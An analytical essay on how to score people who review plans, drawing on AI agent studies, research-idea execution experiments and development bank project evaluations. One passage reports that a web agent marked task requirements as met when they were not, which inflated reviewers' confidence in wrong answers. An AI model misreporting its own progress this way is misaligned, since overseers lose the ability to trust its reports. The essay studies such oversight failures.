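Some tasks have no single right result to put in the reference. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies. In the first, 12 people used an AI agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. The ticket price depended on the day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. In another task, the agent had to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. Three attempts gave reasonable but incomplete answers by a route the researchers had not anticipated. All three would be wrong under a fixed answer key, even if the user were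 satisfied.

### Running each plan many times

Luck is the easiest of these problems to reduce, because a simulator can run the same plan again. The fully automatic group already provides repeated runs, since all 63 members had the same television repair plan. The agent completed the task for 44% of them, or about 28 people. If each participant is scored against their own run, two people who gave the same answer about the same plan can receive opposite marks. Pooling the 63 runs gives everyone the same answer key.

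The example from the first section shows how much repetition can help. In that example, half the plans are sound and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half are flawed and succeed 50% of the time. The researcher could run each plan ten times and label it sound if at least seven runs succeed, or run it 25 times and require at least 17 successes.

| Runs per plan | Finds every flaw, no false alarms | Hit rate 0.70, false-alarm rate 0.20 | Approves every plan |
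|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 59% | 65% |
| 10 | 85% | 68% | 53% |
| 25 | 95% | 73% | 50% |

Ten runs are enough to rank the three reviewers correctly, and with 25 runs their scores come close to their true values of 100%, 75% and 50%. The researcher must choose a cut-off, and the best one depends on how often sound and flawed plans succeed, which nobody knows at the start. It is safer to report each plan's success rate and check whether a different cut-off changes the ranking of reviewers.

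Repeating the runs doesn't correct for an executor that makes the same mistake every time. The agent completed the trip in about four of 63 runs, and another thousand runs would only give a more precise estimate of its failure rate. To find out whether the plan or the agent was at fault, a researcher has to give the plan to other executors.

### Changing the executor

In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) ran the same plans with three more recent AI models. Their tasks came from simulated customer service desks and office software. For each task they wrote two plans that differed only in which piece of information the agent should look up first. Both orders were acceptable. They also ran every task without a plan and repeated each combination three times. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded on 13 airline tasks.

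| Executor | No plan | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.5% | 66.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.5% | 59.0% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.8% | 30.8% | 33.3% |

Changing the model that carried out plan A changed its success rate by as much as 36 points, whereas changing the plan changed any one model's success rate by at most 8. A reviewer who approved plan A would look about twice as good with GPT-5.6 Luna carrying it out as with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Li and colleagues deliberately compared two acceptable plans, and a plan with a serious flaw could make a much larger difference. The better plan also appears to depend on the model, with A ahead for one and B for another, but each success rate comes from only 39 runs, so the differences between plans could be due to chance.

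Using one executor for every plan makes the comparison fairer, since every plan faces the same weaknesses. It also makes sense if that executor will carry out the plans in practice, and if the reviewers know what it can and cannot do. But the results then show which plans suit that executor. Using several executors gives a better indication of whether a plan is sound in general. If a plan fails with one executor and succeeds with the others, the executor is probably at fault. If it fails with all of them, the plan is the most likely cause, although an error in the simulator would produce the same result.

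GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 61.5% of the airline runs where it had no plan, so success with a plan is weak evidence that the plan was good. The same may be true of the card payment plan in the older experiment, which nobody compared with runs that had no plan.

Even this baseline can mislead, which is the "default trap" in the paper's title. In one set of shop tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna followed its plans closely, looking up item A first in 91% of runs with plan A and less than 1% of runs with plan B. But plan A asked for what the model usually did anyway. It looked up A first in 85% of runs without a plan, so comparing only those runs with the plan A runs would suggest that it barely used the plan. In a separate test, reversing the order of a customer's account list changed the model's usual choice, cutting the share of no-plan runs that began with A from 97% to zero. A researcher measuring what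 a plan contributed therefore needs to vary such details too, or the plan's apparent value may depend on how the simulator sorts its records.

Li and colleagues also measured how consistently an executor follows a plan. They ran each plan twice and recorded the model's first action. That action differed between the two runs 0% to 18% of the time, depending on the model, task type and plan. This measure covers only the first action, but it confirms that newer executors still need repeated runs.

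### Judging the plan and the run separately

Another approach is to score the plan and its execution separately and use any disagreement to locate the fault. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this on 4,209 test cases. An AI judge decides whether a plan is correct, grades it from 0 to 1 and looks for six kinds of error, such as violating a constraint or misusing a tool. The judge has a reference for comparison, but its instructions do not treat a different route as a logical error if that route is feasible and meets the task's constraints. A bad plan score points to a planning problem, while a good plan score followed by a failed run points to the executor, as with the trip to Japan.

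The researchers then checked whether better plan scores led to better results. Three AI models drafted plans for 400 simulated tasks and revised each plan after a second AI system criticised it. The same executor ran both versions. On the 200 customer service tasks, the share of plans that the judge considered correct rose by 30 to 41 percentage points after revision, but the average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.03 to 0.07. On the other 200 tasks, the share considered correct rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, and the similarity between the agent's actions and a reference run rose by 3 to 6 points.

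Both keys show an improvement, but the plan judge shows a larger one than the simulator. If every newly "correct" plan had turned a failure into a success, the reward on the customer service tasks would have risen by at least 0.30. Some of the flaws may have been real but harmless in the simulator, and some of the repaired plans may have failed because of the executor. The revised plans may also have fit the judge's criteria better without being much better plans. A human reviewer who made the same corrections would get a high score from the plan judge and a modest one from the simulator, and the data don't show which score is more accurate.

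### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

Researchers sometimes judge a review tool by whether it makes people faster or more confident, because speed and confidence are much easier to measure than accuracy. The final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues shows why neither can replace an answer key. Twelve people checked answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. They used either a standard record of the agent's actions or a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. They reviewed finished work, not plans, but the questions had known answers, so the researchers could score every verdict.

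With the new interface, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds, down from 271 with the standard record. Average confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, and accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 verdicts) to 77.1% (37 of 48). The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, but wrongly rejected two correct answers with the standard record and none with the new interface.

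Confidence rose most among people who accepted a wrong answer, from an average of 3.6 with the standard record to 4.8 with the new interface. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements contributed, because one appeared whenever the agent recorded a requirement as met, even if it was not. With only 12 participants, the study cannot rule out a moderate gain or loss in accuracy. But a company that tested the interface only for speed and confidence would have recorded an improvement in both, even though its reviewers still missed 11 of every 24 errors.

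## Research ideas carried out by other researchers

A simulator can show only the problems that its builders included. Carrying out a plan in the real world removes that limit but takes far more work. In a study by Si and colleagues, researchers carried out 43 ideas and spent an average of 103 hours on each. Si and colleagues wanted to compare ideas written by people with ideas written by AI, but their data can also be used to grade the experts who scored the ideas beforehand, because each idea was scored again after it was carried out.

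### One set of ideas, scored twice

The ideas came from an earlier experiment. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers to propose new ways of prompting language models, which means wording and arranging their instructions. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same topics. Every proposal included a step-by-step experiment plan, and a language model rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide who had written them. Seventy-nine experts scored them from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. Each idea received two to four reviews, which took about half an hour each.

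For the follow-up, Si and colleagues randomly assigned 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas to the researchers, who submitted their code and a short paper. The second-round reviewers, who did not know whether an idea came from a person or an AI, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table shows the average scores and the correlation between the ideas' early and late scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the early scores predicted the late ones perfectly, and 0 would mean they were no help in predicting them.

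| Score | Human ideas, before → after | Correlation | AI ideas, before → after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. On effectiveness, they fell 1.83 points more (p = 0.003). The human ideas ended with higher scores, but the difference was not significant when each idea counted once (p = 0.27 for effectiveness). It was significant when each of the 181 reviews counted separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence.

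### How well the first reviewers did

The first group of reviewers predicted poorly. They expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the human ones by 1.17 points, but the AI ideas ended up 0.66 points less effective. Among the human ideas and among the AI ideas, their scores barely correlated with how well the ideas did. These correlations are imprecise because there were only 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. For effectiveness, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.47 for the human ideas and from −0.25 to 0.54 for the AI ideas. The reviewers may have had some ability to predict which ideas would do well, but there is no sign that they had much.

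The reviewers also hardly agreed with each other. In the first-round study, Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two halves, used one half to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and reviewers of finished papers at a large AI conference in 2021 agreed 66% of the time.

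The spread of the effectiveness scores also suggests that reviewers agreed little. Individual scores for the human ideas had a standard deviation of 1.76, and each idea had an average of 2.43 reviews. If two reviews of the same idea had no more in common than reviews of different ideas, the ideas' average scores would have a standard deviation of 1.76/√2.43, or 1.13. The actual figure was 1.14. The AI ideas came in two overlapping sets, one ranked by the agent and the other by a researcher. The actual figure was 1.23 for the first set, against an expected 1.06, and 0.99 for the second, against an expected 1.02. Only the set ranked by the agent therefore shows much sign that reviewers were responding to the same qualities in an idea.

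Averages this noisy cannot predict results well, even if individual reviewers have some insight. If the scores of any two reviewers of the same plan correlate at *r*, the average of *k* reviewers can correlate with a later result by at most

maximum correlation = √(*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

With *r* = 0.1, the limit is about 0.46 for 2.4 reviewers per plan and 0.73 for ten. So a low correlation in a study with two or three reviewers per plan is weak evidence that experts in general cannot judge plans.

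### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

Many first-round reviewers avoided predicting whether an idea would work. One wrote of an AI-generated idea for reducing social bias, "This is pretty hard to predict", then assessed the paper that would result if the experiments succeeded. Once researchers had carried out the ideas, almost all reviewers discussed the results, and their scores often depended on them. They also criticised missing comparisons, unsuitable measures, high costs and results that might not generalise. Si and colleagues found that first-round reviewers had almost entirely overlooked most of these problems.

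Some of the faults that later reviewers found were visible in the plans. "Adaptive Contextual Pruning", an idea for summarising long documents, had a language model rate every passage of the source again after each 100 tokens (word fragments) of summary. A later reviewer complained that this took a great deal of computation, which someone reading the plan could have worked out. Another idea, for making an AI's replies more empathetic, showed no marked improvement over a basic instruction to be empathetic, and nobody could have known that from the plan alone. The first reviewers overlooked a flaw in the summarising plan, but with the empathy plan they at most failed to predict a result.

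Reviewers also gave plans credit for steps that were never carried out. One AI idea proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, and a first-round reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used an AI judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. First-round overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement but only 0.10 with feasibility, so reviewers apparently gave little weight to whether a plan was practical.

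### Other explanations for the drop

The AI ideas' scores would probably have dropped somewhat even if no one had carried the ideas out. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, while the two full sets of AI ideas in the first round had averaged 5.48 and 5.57. The human ideas that researchers carried out had averaged 4.83, below the 5.10 for all human ideas. When scores are noisy, groups with unusually high or low scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, which is called regression to the mean. If we use the full sets as the starting point, the difference between the AI ideas' drop in effectiveness and the human ideas' drop shrinks from 1.83 to about 1.1 points, which is near the edge of statistical significance. The same adjustment removes between a fifth and a third of the difference for excitement.

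Dropout may have helped produce the high starting score. The gap between 6.00 and the full sets is larger than random assignment would usually produce, and only 43 of the 66 people who began the task finished it. Participants may have been more willing to finish projects that looked promising, although Si and colleagues attribute all but one of the withdrawals to personal reasons. In the remaining case, the idea was so vague that the participant had to invent part of the method. The researchers excluded that idea, so a reviewer who had predicted the problem would get no credit.

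The researcher's skill matters here too, as it did in the simulator. Random assignment makes a systematic advantage for one group less likely, and reviewers gave both groups almost the same marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. But only one person carried out each idea, so we can't tell whether a particular project failed because of the idea or the researcher. This uncertainty affects the correlations more than the comparison between groups.

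The researchers made about three permitted changes to experimental details in each project. Some changes may have hurt the AI ideas, six of which lost a planned human evaluation. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still dropped far more than the human ideas' scores. Other changes repaired a plan. One AI idea called for a set of ethical dilemmas that did not exist, so the researcher removed that set from the plan. A reviewer who caught the mistake in advance would have been right, but the project's final score would not reflect the mistake.

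The final scores are also opinions, mostly from different people, though about a third of the 58 later reviewers also appear in the paper's list of first-round reviewers. The effectiveness score is the closest to a factual record because the form defined it by how the method compared with established alternatives, with a 5 meaning mixed results and an 8 meaning strong, consistent improvements. For the overall score, reviewers judged whether a major conference would accept the paper. The human ideas kept their effectiveness score but lost 0.63 points overall, so the later reviewers may have judged finished papers more strictly than the first reviewers judged proposals.

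Noise and dropout could explain much of the gap between the human and AI ideas. Even allowing for both, the data contain no evidence that the first reviewers' early scores were a good guide to which projects would succeed.

### Scoring the specific objection

A stricter method would grade individual objections instead of overall scores. Before the work begins, the reviewer states what will fail and what observation would show it. For example, a reviewer might write, "This method will not beat a plain request to reason step by step on these maths problems." Afterwards, someone who does not know who wrote the objection compares it with the code and results and marks it confirmed, refuted or untested. If the executor had to change the plan for the reason the reviewer gave, as with the missing dataset, the objection counts as confirmed.

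Suppose a reviewer makes ten objections, of which six are confirmed, two refuted and two untested. The reviewer was right about six of the eight tested objections, or 75%. But many research ideas fail to beat the existing methods, so a pessimist who always predicts this would also score well. To correct for this, the scorer can check the same objections against other projects chosen at random. If half of the objections hold there as well, only 25 of the 75 percentage points reflect knowledge of the plan. The scorer also needs to count how many of the project's failures the reviewer named, or someone who makes a single safe objection would get a perfect score.

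The data from the execution study allow a rough version of this, because the first-round reviewers gave written reasons for their scores and Si and colleagues have released their data. One person could extract objections from the early reviews without seeing the results, and another could check them against the results. The published analysis counts how many ideas drew each type of comment, which does not show whether a particular prediction came true. Since nobody asked the reviewers to name specific failures, many of their comments would be too vague or conditional to check. The data also can't give a useful score for each reviewer. First-round reviewers wrote an average of 3.8 reviews, and researchers carried out only about a third of the ideas, so a typical reviewer judged little more than one idea that researchers later tested.

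One human idea shows why a reviewer's objection has to be precise. The idea was a system that would make a language model act as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge, even when users tried to trick it. Reviewers gave it 4.0 for expected effectiveness, and it later scored 7.0. The finished system cut the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks from 49.5% to 24.6%. It detected the forbidden topic and picked an answer at random, which would be right about a quarter of the time with four choices. A prediction that the system would fail to lower the model's score was therefore wrong, but a prediction that users could trick it would be untested, because the paper reports no attempts to do so. The researchers could also publish their papers, which gave them a reason to present their projects in a good light.

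### Cheaper execution

Si and colleagues paid about $2,700 to have each idea carried out, at $20 an hour plus a $600 completion bonus, not counting computing or reviews. AI agents can now do some of this work for much less. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a system that turns hundreds of AI-written research ideas into code and runs them in parallel. It successfully ran over 90% of the ideas for one set of problems about the initial training of language models.

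Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, used this kind of execution to build an answer key. Three AI models proposed and carried out changes to working solutions for eight past machine-learning competitions. Half the time, the researchers asked for a plausible change that would make the score worse. This resembles planting flaws, except that running the change shows whether the flaw was real. Many changes moved the score in the opposite direction from the one intended. Five models then saw the idea and code for each change and predicted its result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the 269 usable ideas. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the actual changes (R² of 0.49), but it underestimated the size of large changes.

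The researchers also tested whether the results depended on the executor. Two AI models carried out the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the results differed by no more than a quarter of the typical spread. In the airline simulations, by contrast, changing the executor made a large difference. The competition ideas were small, and many specified exact settings. Results diverged when an idea left choices open, such as which extra data to use, or when one model's run failed. Real execution is therefore a fairer standard for scoring reviewers when the plan is precise.

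*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had the person or AI model being tested choose experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code. Each of the eight research tasks had a budget of 40 hours on one H100 AI processor. At least two of the 24 recruited experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was the baseline for comparison. The main measure is the compute the expert needed to reach a given task score, divided by the compute the model needed. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 scores 2. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

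This measures how well someone chooses a series of experiments while learning from each result, rather than how well they judge one plan in advance. In a separate test that comes closer to plan review, Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models the descriptions of 1,173 of these experiments, along with earlier results from the same run, and asked them to predict each score. They divided each error by the average change between earlier scores in that run. Predicting that each score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.608. To see how much error was due to chance, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that even someone who knew an experiment's true average result would have an error of at least 0.211. The best models' average error was about halfway between those two figures. Scoring a reviewer without the second figure would mean blaming them for errors that no one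 could avoid.

### Predicting which idea will win

Using experiments that other people have already published takes even fewer resources. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked which had done better on most of the tests. Twenty-five experts judged 45 pairs in their own research areas, five to a pair. Their majority verdict was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given access to related papers was right on 29 of the same pairs (64.4%). With only 45 pairs, that difference could be due to chance.

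The experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to agreement in conference reviewing. But five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps to decide it. As in the first round of the execution study, the experts seem to have had little shared sense of which idea would win. They spent only nine minutes on each pair, however, and might have done better with more time.

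The trained model was correct on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs, so past results contain patterns that help predict new ones. The researchers also had it predict whether each of 33 unpublished ideas, apparently from the same execution project, would beat its baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve on. It was right about 21 of them (63.6%), too few to rule out guessing. This answer key is better than reviewers' overall scores because it depends on measured results. But the 63.6% means little unless we also know how many of the ideas failed.

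How researchers pair the ideas also affects the answer key. Wen and colleagues compared ideas only within the same paper, because different papers may use different settings or data. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public rankings, which combine results from many papers. A small model trained on these pairs was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But an idea can rank higher because it was tuned more carefully, and a reviewer who picks the better idea is then scored as wrong.

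Other studies judge research proposals without running them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used experienced researchers' preferences within 92 pairs of AI safety proposals as their answer key. They estimated human agreement at 77% after letting researchers discuss their differences and keeping only judgments made with strong confidence. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the key 60% of the time. Such a key can cover questions that no quick experiment can settle, but agreement with it doesn't show that the preferred proposal would work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes a blind comparison in which a judge read only the text of 26 pairs of ideas. In ten pairs, the judge preferred an untested rewrite to the version that the original researchers had carried out. Some of those rewrites may have been better, so these choices aren't necessarily mistakes.

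### What quick tests leave out

A key based on fast experiments covers only plans that someone can test quickly, and these lack much of what makes other plans hard to review. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that run on one processor and have a clear measure of success, which usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. The tasks don't require anyone to choose which problem is worth solving or to coordinate with other people. The clinic in the first section, by contrast, has to decide whether shorter waits are worth the inconvenience to its older patients, which a scoring program can't determine.

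Even within AI research, a clear measure makes the work easier. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the practice scores. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see the scores while they worked. But in most real plans, choosing what to measure is part of the job, and a reviewer may need to object to that choice.

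Watching the start of a slow project does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models and a range of statistical methods the settings and first 20% of 682 AI training runs and asked them to predict the rest. The best forecasters predicted smooth progress curves quite well, but none could reliably tell in advance which runs would fail. A separate test used pairs of runs that differed by a code change, which took effect only after the part the forecasters had seen. Two of the language models ordered all 36 pairs correctly from a description of the change, while picking whichever run was ahead at that point was right only 46% of the time. For those runs, the plan was a better guide than the early results, and an answer key based on the first 20% would have marked many correct predictions wrong.

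## Development projects rated years after approval

Development banks lend governments money for roads, power lines, schools and clinics. They review each plan before approving the loan and rate the project when it ends, so they have records of both the initial judgment and the result for thousands of plans. The African Development Bank's *Evaluation of the Quality at Entry* (2018) used such records to test whether the bank's reviews from 2013 to 2017 identified the right things. The evaluators defined "quality at entry" as the extent to which a project, when the bank's board approves it, is ready to start and likely to achieve its intended outcomes.

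### From first review to completion report

At this bank, a plan for a public project goes through three reviews as a short concept note, then the same three as a full proposal. First, colleagues picked by the project's manager comment on it without set criteria. Staff in the bank's country offices then score it against 33 criteria, in what the bank calls a Readiness Review. Finally, a country team meets to discuss it. After the project ends, a completion report records how far the project achieved each planned outcome.

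The evaluators suspected that the Readiness Review measured the wrong things, so they built a stricter checklist from the practices of other development banks. It scores plans from 0 to 4 on each of evaluability, economic analysis, readiness for implementation and risk management. A plan is evaluable if it backs its reasoning with evidence and names measurable outcomes. The checklist is also more specific than the Readiness Review. For example, the Readiness Review has a criterion about procurement "arrangements", while the checklist covers whether the bidding documents exist.

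### Twenty finished projects

The evaluators tried the checklist on 20 completed investment projects. They called a project "high performing" if it achieved at least 70% of each planned outcome, and "lower performing" otherwise, although the report's summary describes high performance as achieving all expected outcomes. The scores for evaluability and readiness each predicted which group a project fell into, and the average of the two predicted it best. A project with an average score of 2.75 had a 0.65 likelihood of being high performing.

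According to the body of the report, the evaluators never tested whether Readiness Review scores predicted performance, because 18 of the 20 projects had the same score, 4 out of 6. Yet the summary says the scores did not predict performance. A review that gives almost every approved plan the same score can't help anyone choose between them. It might still have been useful if low scores had led the bank to reject or repair weak plans before the board saw them, but project managers told the evaluators that the bank rarely stopped a public project over its quality. Most of those interviewed called the review a box-ticking exercise. The evaluators blame the scoring method, which averages a few criteria that matter with many that don't.

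The checklist's results look almost too good. A one-point rise in the average score multiplied the odds of high performance by 96. Together with the 0.65 likelihood at 2.75, this gives the whole curve:

odds of high performance = (0.65 / 0.35) × 96^(score − 2.75)

| Checklist score | Likelihood of high performance |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | 16% |
| 2.50 | 37% |
| 2.75 | 65% |
| 3.00 | 85% |
| 3.25 | 95% |

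If the curve is right, half a point on a four-point scale separates a project that will probably fall short from one that will probably do well. Very small samples often produce curves this steep, because the model fits chance variation as well as real patterns.

### Why the threshold needs a fresh test

The bank's management objected that the 20 projects were too few and did not represent the bank's portfolio. The evaluators had chosen projects approved after 2010 that already had completion reports, rather than drawing a random sample, so a project still under way in 2018 could not be included.

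The evaluators also used the same 20 projects to pick two of the four subjects, combine those two into one score, and set the threshold, so some of the fit must come from choosing whatever happened to work on these projects. A common rule of thumb for this kind of model is to have about ten cases in the smaller group for each factor tested. With 20 projects, the smaller group has at most ten, enough for about one factor, but the evaluators tested several. They give no margin of error for the 0.65. For comparison, a simple success rate of 13 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 85%.

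The assessors, who had at least ten years' experience in the relevant sector, scored the original project documents, but the report does not say whether they knew how the projects had ended. Research on outcome bias suggests that someone who knows a road project stalled over its bidding documents may mark that part of the plan more harshly. Hiding the results from the assessors would remove this doubt.

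The evaluation also includes something close to a fresh test, on 24 projects still under way in Cameroon, Kenya, Morocco, Senegal and Zimbabwe. Of the projects below the 2.75 threshold, 10% were making good progress, compared with 62% of those that met it. The reported test statistic matches counts of one in ten projects below the threshold and eight in 13 that met it. If we treat a score below 2.75 as a flag and poor progress as a sign of a flawed plan, the checklist flagged nine of 14 flawed plans and one of nine sound ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.6, or 1.4 with the correction for small samples.

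That is encouraging, but "good progress" here meant that the project had spent its loan roughly on schedule, not that it had helped anyone. The evaluators could also use interviews about the running projects when they judged quality at entry, so the two ratings were not fully independent. A larger share of plans scored above the threshold in countries that manage public investment well (75%) than in weaker countries (47%). Governments in the stronger countries may both write better plans and carry them out better, so a good score could predict success even if the plan itself made little difference.

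A better test should now be possible. The assessors scored 85 investment projects approved between 2013 and 2017, and many have probably finished since, so someone could compare their scores with their completion reports. They would first have to resolve an inconsistency in the assessors' report. It puts the yearly averages of the combined score between 2.64 and 2.75, but its averages for evaluability and readiness imply a combined score of almost 3 or more in every year. Until someone explains the difference, it is hard to trust the finding that about half of the projects fell below the threshold.

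### What completion ratings reward

Even a large, blind test would still rely on the completion report's definition of success. Development banks usually rate a project against its own stated objectives. Bulman, Kolkma and Kraay (2015), in *Good Countries or Good Projects?*, analysed 3,821 World Bank projects and 1,342 from the Asian Development Bank. They warn that some of the variation in ratings may reflect how ambitious the objectives were.

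Suppose one clinic plans to cut its waiting time by ten days and cuts it by six, while another plans to cut it by three days and succeeds. Under the African bank's 70% rule, the first project is lower performing and the second is high performing, although the first cut the wait by twice as many days. A reviewer who said the second plan aimed too low would be marked wrong because the project met its target.

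The rule also favours plans with fewer promised outcomes. If each outcome independently has a 90% chance of reaching the required level, a project with one outcome is rated high performing 90% of the time, and a project with five only 59% of the time.

A project's objectives can also change after approval. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group rates projects against objectives set at approval "or revised subsequently", according to its *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2020*. There are often good reasons to revise a target, but if a reviewer warns that a target is unrealistic and the project team later lowers it, the project may be rated a success and the warning counted as a false alarm.

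*What influences World Bank project evaluations?* (Kilby and Michaelowa, 2016) cites research suggesting that evaluators treat a 10% economic return as the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory when they have such a figure. A fixed threshold like this would limit the advantage of setting modest aims, but only for projects whose benefits can be valued in money.

Ratings also depend on documentation, because the Independent Evaluation Group gives poor ratings to projects that lack evidence of their achievements. A plan with clear indicators and a schedule for collecting data therefore has an advantage even if it does no more good than another plan. This could explain part of the African checklist's success, since evaluability makes up half of the combined score. The bank's management pointed to a much larger study, of 853 projects at the Inter-American Development Bank, in which sound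 project logic and economic analysis were associated with better performance but better monitoring was not. That result makes it less likely that the checklist succeeded only because of good record-keeping, and it suggests that economic analysis, which the combined score leaves out, may matter.

Because projects take so long to complete, banks also watch early indicators, such as the time from approval to the first payment of the loan. At the African Development Bank, this fell from an average of about 17.6 months for projects approved in 2013 to 12 months for those approved in 2015 and 2016. Quality as measured by the checklist did not change significantly over the period, but a manager who used time to first payment as a proxy outcome would have concluded that plans were getting much better. Time to first payment was unrelated to either the checklist score or later progress. Staff said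 that teams sometimes designed projects with a small early payment to meet the bank's rules. The length of the review before approval was no more informative than time to first payment.

All these measures also leave out plans that the bank turned down.

### When a warning prevents the failure

Reviewers of real plans are supposed to change them. If a reviewer notices that a road project has no engineering study and the team commissions one, the road may be finished on time. The records then show a warning followed by a success, which looks like a false alarm, so a bank that is good at acting on warnings will make its reviewers look less accurate.

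Suppose a reviewer reads 100 plans, of which 40 are flawed, and flags 30 of the flawed plans and 10 of the sound ones. The reviewer's d′ is 1.64. Suppose also that flawed plans fail 60% of the time, sound plans fail 20% of the time, and repaired plans fail as often as sound ones. The table shows how the reviewer's score changes if researchers use the outcomes as the answer key.

| Flaws repaired after a flag | Failures among the 40 flagged plans | Failures among the 60 other plans | d′ with outcomes as the key |
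|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16 | 0.63 |
| Half | 14 | 16 | 0.24 |
| All | 8 | 16 | −0.23 |

When the team repairs every flaw the reviewer finds, the flagged plans fail less often than the others, and the reviewer seems to do worse than guessing. Yet the reviews have prevented 12 failures. The only evidence is the drop in total failures from 36 to 24, which nobody can see without knowing how many plans would have failed if the team had ignored the reviewer.

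The evaluators followed reviewers' comments on 25 of the African bank's projects through to the final plans and found that project teams had verifiably addressed about half. The figure was 45.6% for comments from country team meetings at the concept stage and 52.3% for Readiness Review comments on the full proposals. The evaluators also counted a comment as addressed if the project manager had rejected it with an explanation, so the share that changed a plan was probably lower. Teams were right to ignore some comments, because about a quarter of those from colleagues and nearly a third of those from country team meetings had nothing to do with quality at entry.

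If about half of all valid warnings lead to repairs, outcomes will badly understate the reviewers' skill. The checklist doesn't solve this problem, because the assessors applied it to the final version of each plan. Its score would miss any flaw that a reviewer had caught and the team had fixed. Testing the reviewers would require the drafts they were given. A bank could keep each draft, list the objections to it, and record which ones the team acted on.

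Another way to score reviewers is to look at the warnings that nobody acted on. The evaluators did something similar for just over 40 of the bank's loans to private companies and financial institutions. They counted the credit risks that were still unaddressed when the board approved each loan, such as a sponsor with too little cash. Each such risk roughly doubled the likelihood of at least one bad result, meaning a long delay, a place on the bank's watch list or a danger of non-repayment. Since nobody fixed these problems, repairs can't hide the value of the warnings. But ignored warnings are not a random sample. Teams may ignore the ones they think are mistaken, which would make reviewers look worse than they are, or the ones that are hardest to fix, which could make reviewers look better.

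### Ratings and predictions at the World Bank

The World Bank also rates quality at entry, but it does so after the project has closed. The rating is half of a score for the bank's own performance. The Independent Evaluation Group reports that the share of projects rated at least moderately satisfactory on quality at entry rose from 58% for those that closed in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 to 75% for those that closed in fiscal years 2018 and 2019. The group treats better project design as one reason why outcome ratings improved over the same years. But the evaluators knew the outcomes when they judged the designs, so the good results may have raised the design ratings instead, and the ratings can't show that anyone could have predicted the results from the plans.

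The outcome ratings also contain errors. A project's manager writes the first completion report, and the evaluation office checks it on paper. For about a quarter of projects, evaluators also write a longer assessment, usually after visiting the country. Kilby and Michaelowa found that the longer assessment changed the rating between satisfactory and unsatisfactory in 16% of 1,590 cases. The office doesn't choose these projects at random, so the error rate for all projects could be higher or lower. If half the plans were flawed and 16% of the ratings were wrong at random, the reviewer in the first section would score a d′ of 0.89 instead of 1.37.

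Evaluations can also come very late. The World Bank approved a vocational training project in Uruguay in 1978. The project ended in 1986, but the evaluators' assessment did not appear until 2006.

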